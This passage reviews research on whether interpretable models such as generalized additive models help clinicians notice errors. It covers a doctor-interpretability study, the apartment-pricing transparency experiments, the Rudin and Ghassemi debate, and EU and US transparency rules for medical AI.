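Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, showed plots of a model to twelve doctors from an intensive care and anaesthesia department in Münster. The model used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined eight of the model's 68 terms, shown as four curves and four heat maps. The researchers had chosen four of the eight terms because those terms contradicted medical knowledge.

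The doctors read individual values correctly 91% of the time. They also judged yes/no statements about the plots, such as whether risk was lowest at a certain breathing rate, and got 83% of 360 right. Guessing would give 50%, and someone who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score 83%. Specialists scored 89% and residents 78%. They made no more errors with heat maps than with curves, although several doctors complained about the heat maps' weak colours and about curves that fluctuated.

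The doctors' agreement on which terms to keep was barely better than chance, with a score of 0.01 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some kept most terms and said they would treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. The same model might therefore look quite different depending on which doctor reviewed it. At least two people should review the terms independently, using criteria they agree on beforehand.

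Log-odds are another obstacle. *Are logistic models really interpretable* concludes from a user study that logistic models give "limited and misleading explanations". Showing the probability with and without a contribution next to its log-odds might help, as long as the display includes a note that the change in probability depends on the other inputs.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

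In the best-known experiments on this question, a transparent model made people worse at noticing errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight variables, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions' predictions were nearly always identical.

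People who saw the two-variable model's coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown an eight-variable black box, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better on average by accepting the prediction.

To test whether people would correct the model's errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected the price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), and a second experiment with 750 new participants found the same. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan.

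In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. With the warning, the difference between the transparent and black-box groups largely disappeared, and both groups made better estimates. The disadvantage also disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before seeing the model.

The results suggest how to design a clinical display, although they come from apartment buyers using a regression with eight coefficients, not doctors reading a table of a patient's contributions. The display can flag values that were rare in the training data, have doctors enter their own estimate first, and show the full list of contributions only after a click. A table with 41 clinical variables, as in PANIC, could easily overwhelm its readers.

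#### Studies with clinicians

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* separates the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. Clinicians estimated gestational age alone, then with a model's prediction, then with an explanation as well. The model reduced their average error, but adding explanations didn't significantly change how much they relied on it or how much they said they trusted it. Their confidence rose at each stage, possibly in part because they were repeating the task. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, as they should if an explanation is useful. The others mostly kept their confidence ratings near the middle of the scale.

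Many studies measure whether explanations increase trust. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, participants rated this on a five-point scale with 0 as neutral. Explanations that list the influence of each input, much as an additive model's table does, scored 0.54, counterfactual explanations 0.37 and rules 0.30. These ratings show which format people like, but more trust is harmful when the prediction is wrong.

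*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on example cases. In another, it rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, so the prediction itself may account for most of the gain.

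### Is transparency worth insisting on?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be the same model. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, users can't be sure whether to trust it in any particular case. Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for many problems, especially those using tables with meaningful variables, and concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

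Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, object to relying on explanations of predictions for individual patients. A heat map doesn't show what the network found in the highlighted region, so a doctor will tend to assume it was something sensible. They argue that rigorous validation protects patients better. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials show they work.

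The asthma case is the best argument against relying on validation alone, because reading the model's asthma term takes seconds and can reveal a danger that validation could miss. Testing the pneumonia model on more records from hospitals with the same treatment practices would have confirmed the pattern, since asthmatics there did die less often. A trial of the model in use might have exposed the danger, but only by putting patients at risk, and it might have included too few asthmatics to detect the harm.

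Critics reply that reading a model's terms catches only problems that a reviewer can see and recognise. Twelve doctors couldn't agree on which terms were acceptable, and reviewers can't see how a scan score was produced, however simple the rest of the sum is. Rudin points to prototype networks as interpretable models for images, but the regions they highlight have since proved unreliable.

The experiments address only part of this dispute. The apartment study is evidence against the claim that showing users a model's workings helps them catch errors case by case. It also supports reviewing a model before release, because the researchers designed their trick apartment by reading the coefficients and noticing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can help developers audit a model. None of these experiments measured whether patients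 do better when a hospital chooses an additive model over a fusion model.

The case for transparency is therefore stronger for the people who build and approve a model than for the doctors who use it at the bedside. A hospital needs to validate any model, but an additive one also lets it look for problems like the misleading link between asthma and lower risk before the model is used on patients.

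### Transparency rules in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override it. The Act doesn't require an interpretable model. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage and not medical devices in general. The device rules were originally due to start in August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing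 them, so builders may want to check the current text.

In the US, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them. An additive model that uses only clinical variables might qualify, but adding an image term disqualifies it, however readable its contributions are, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.
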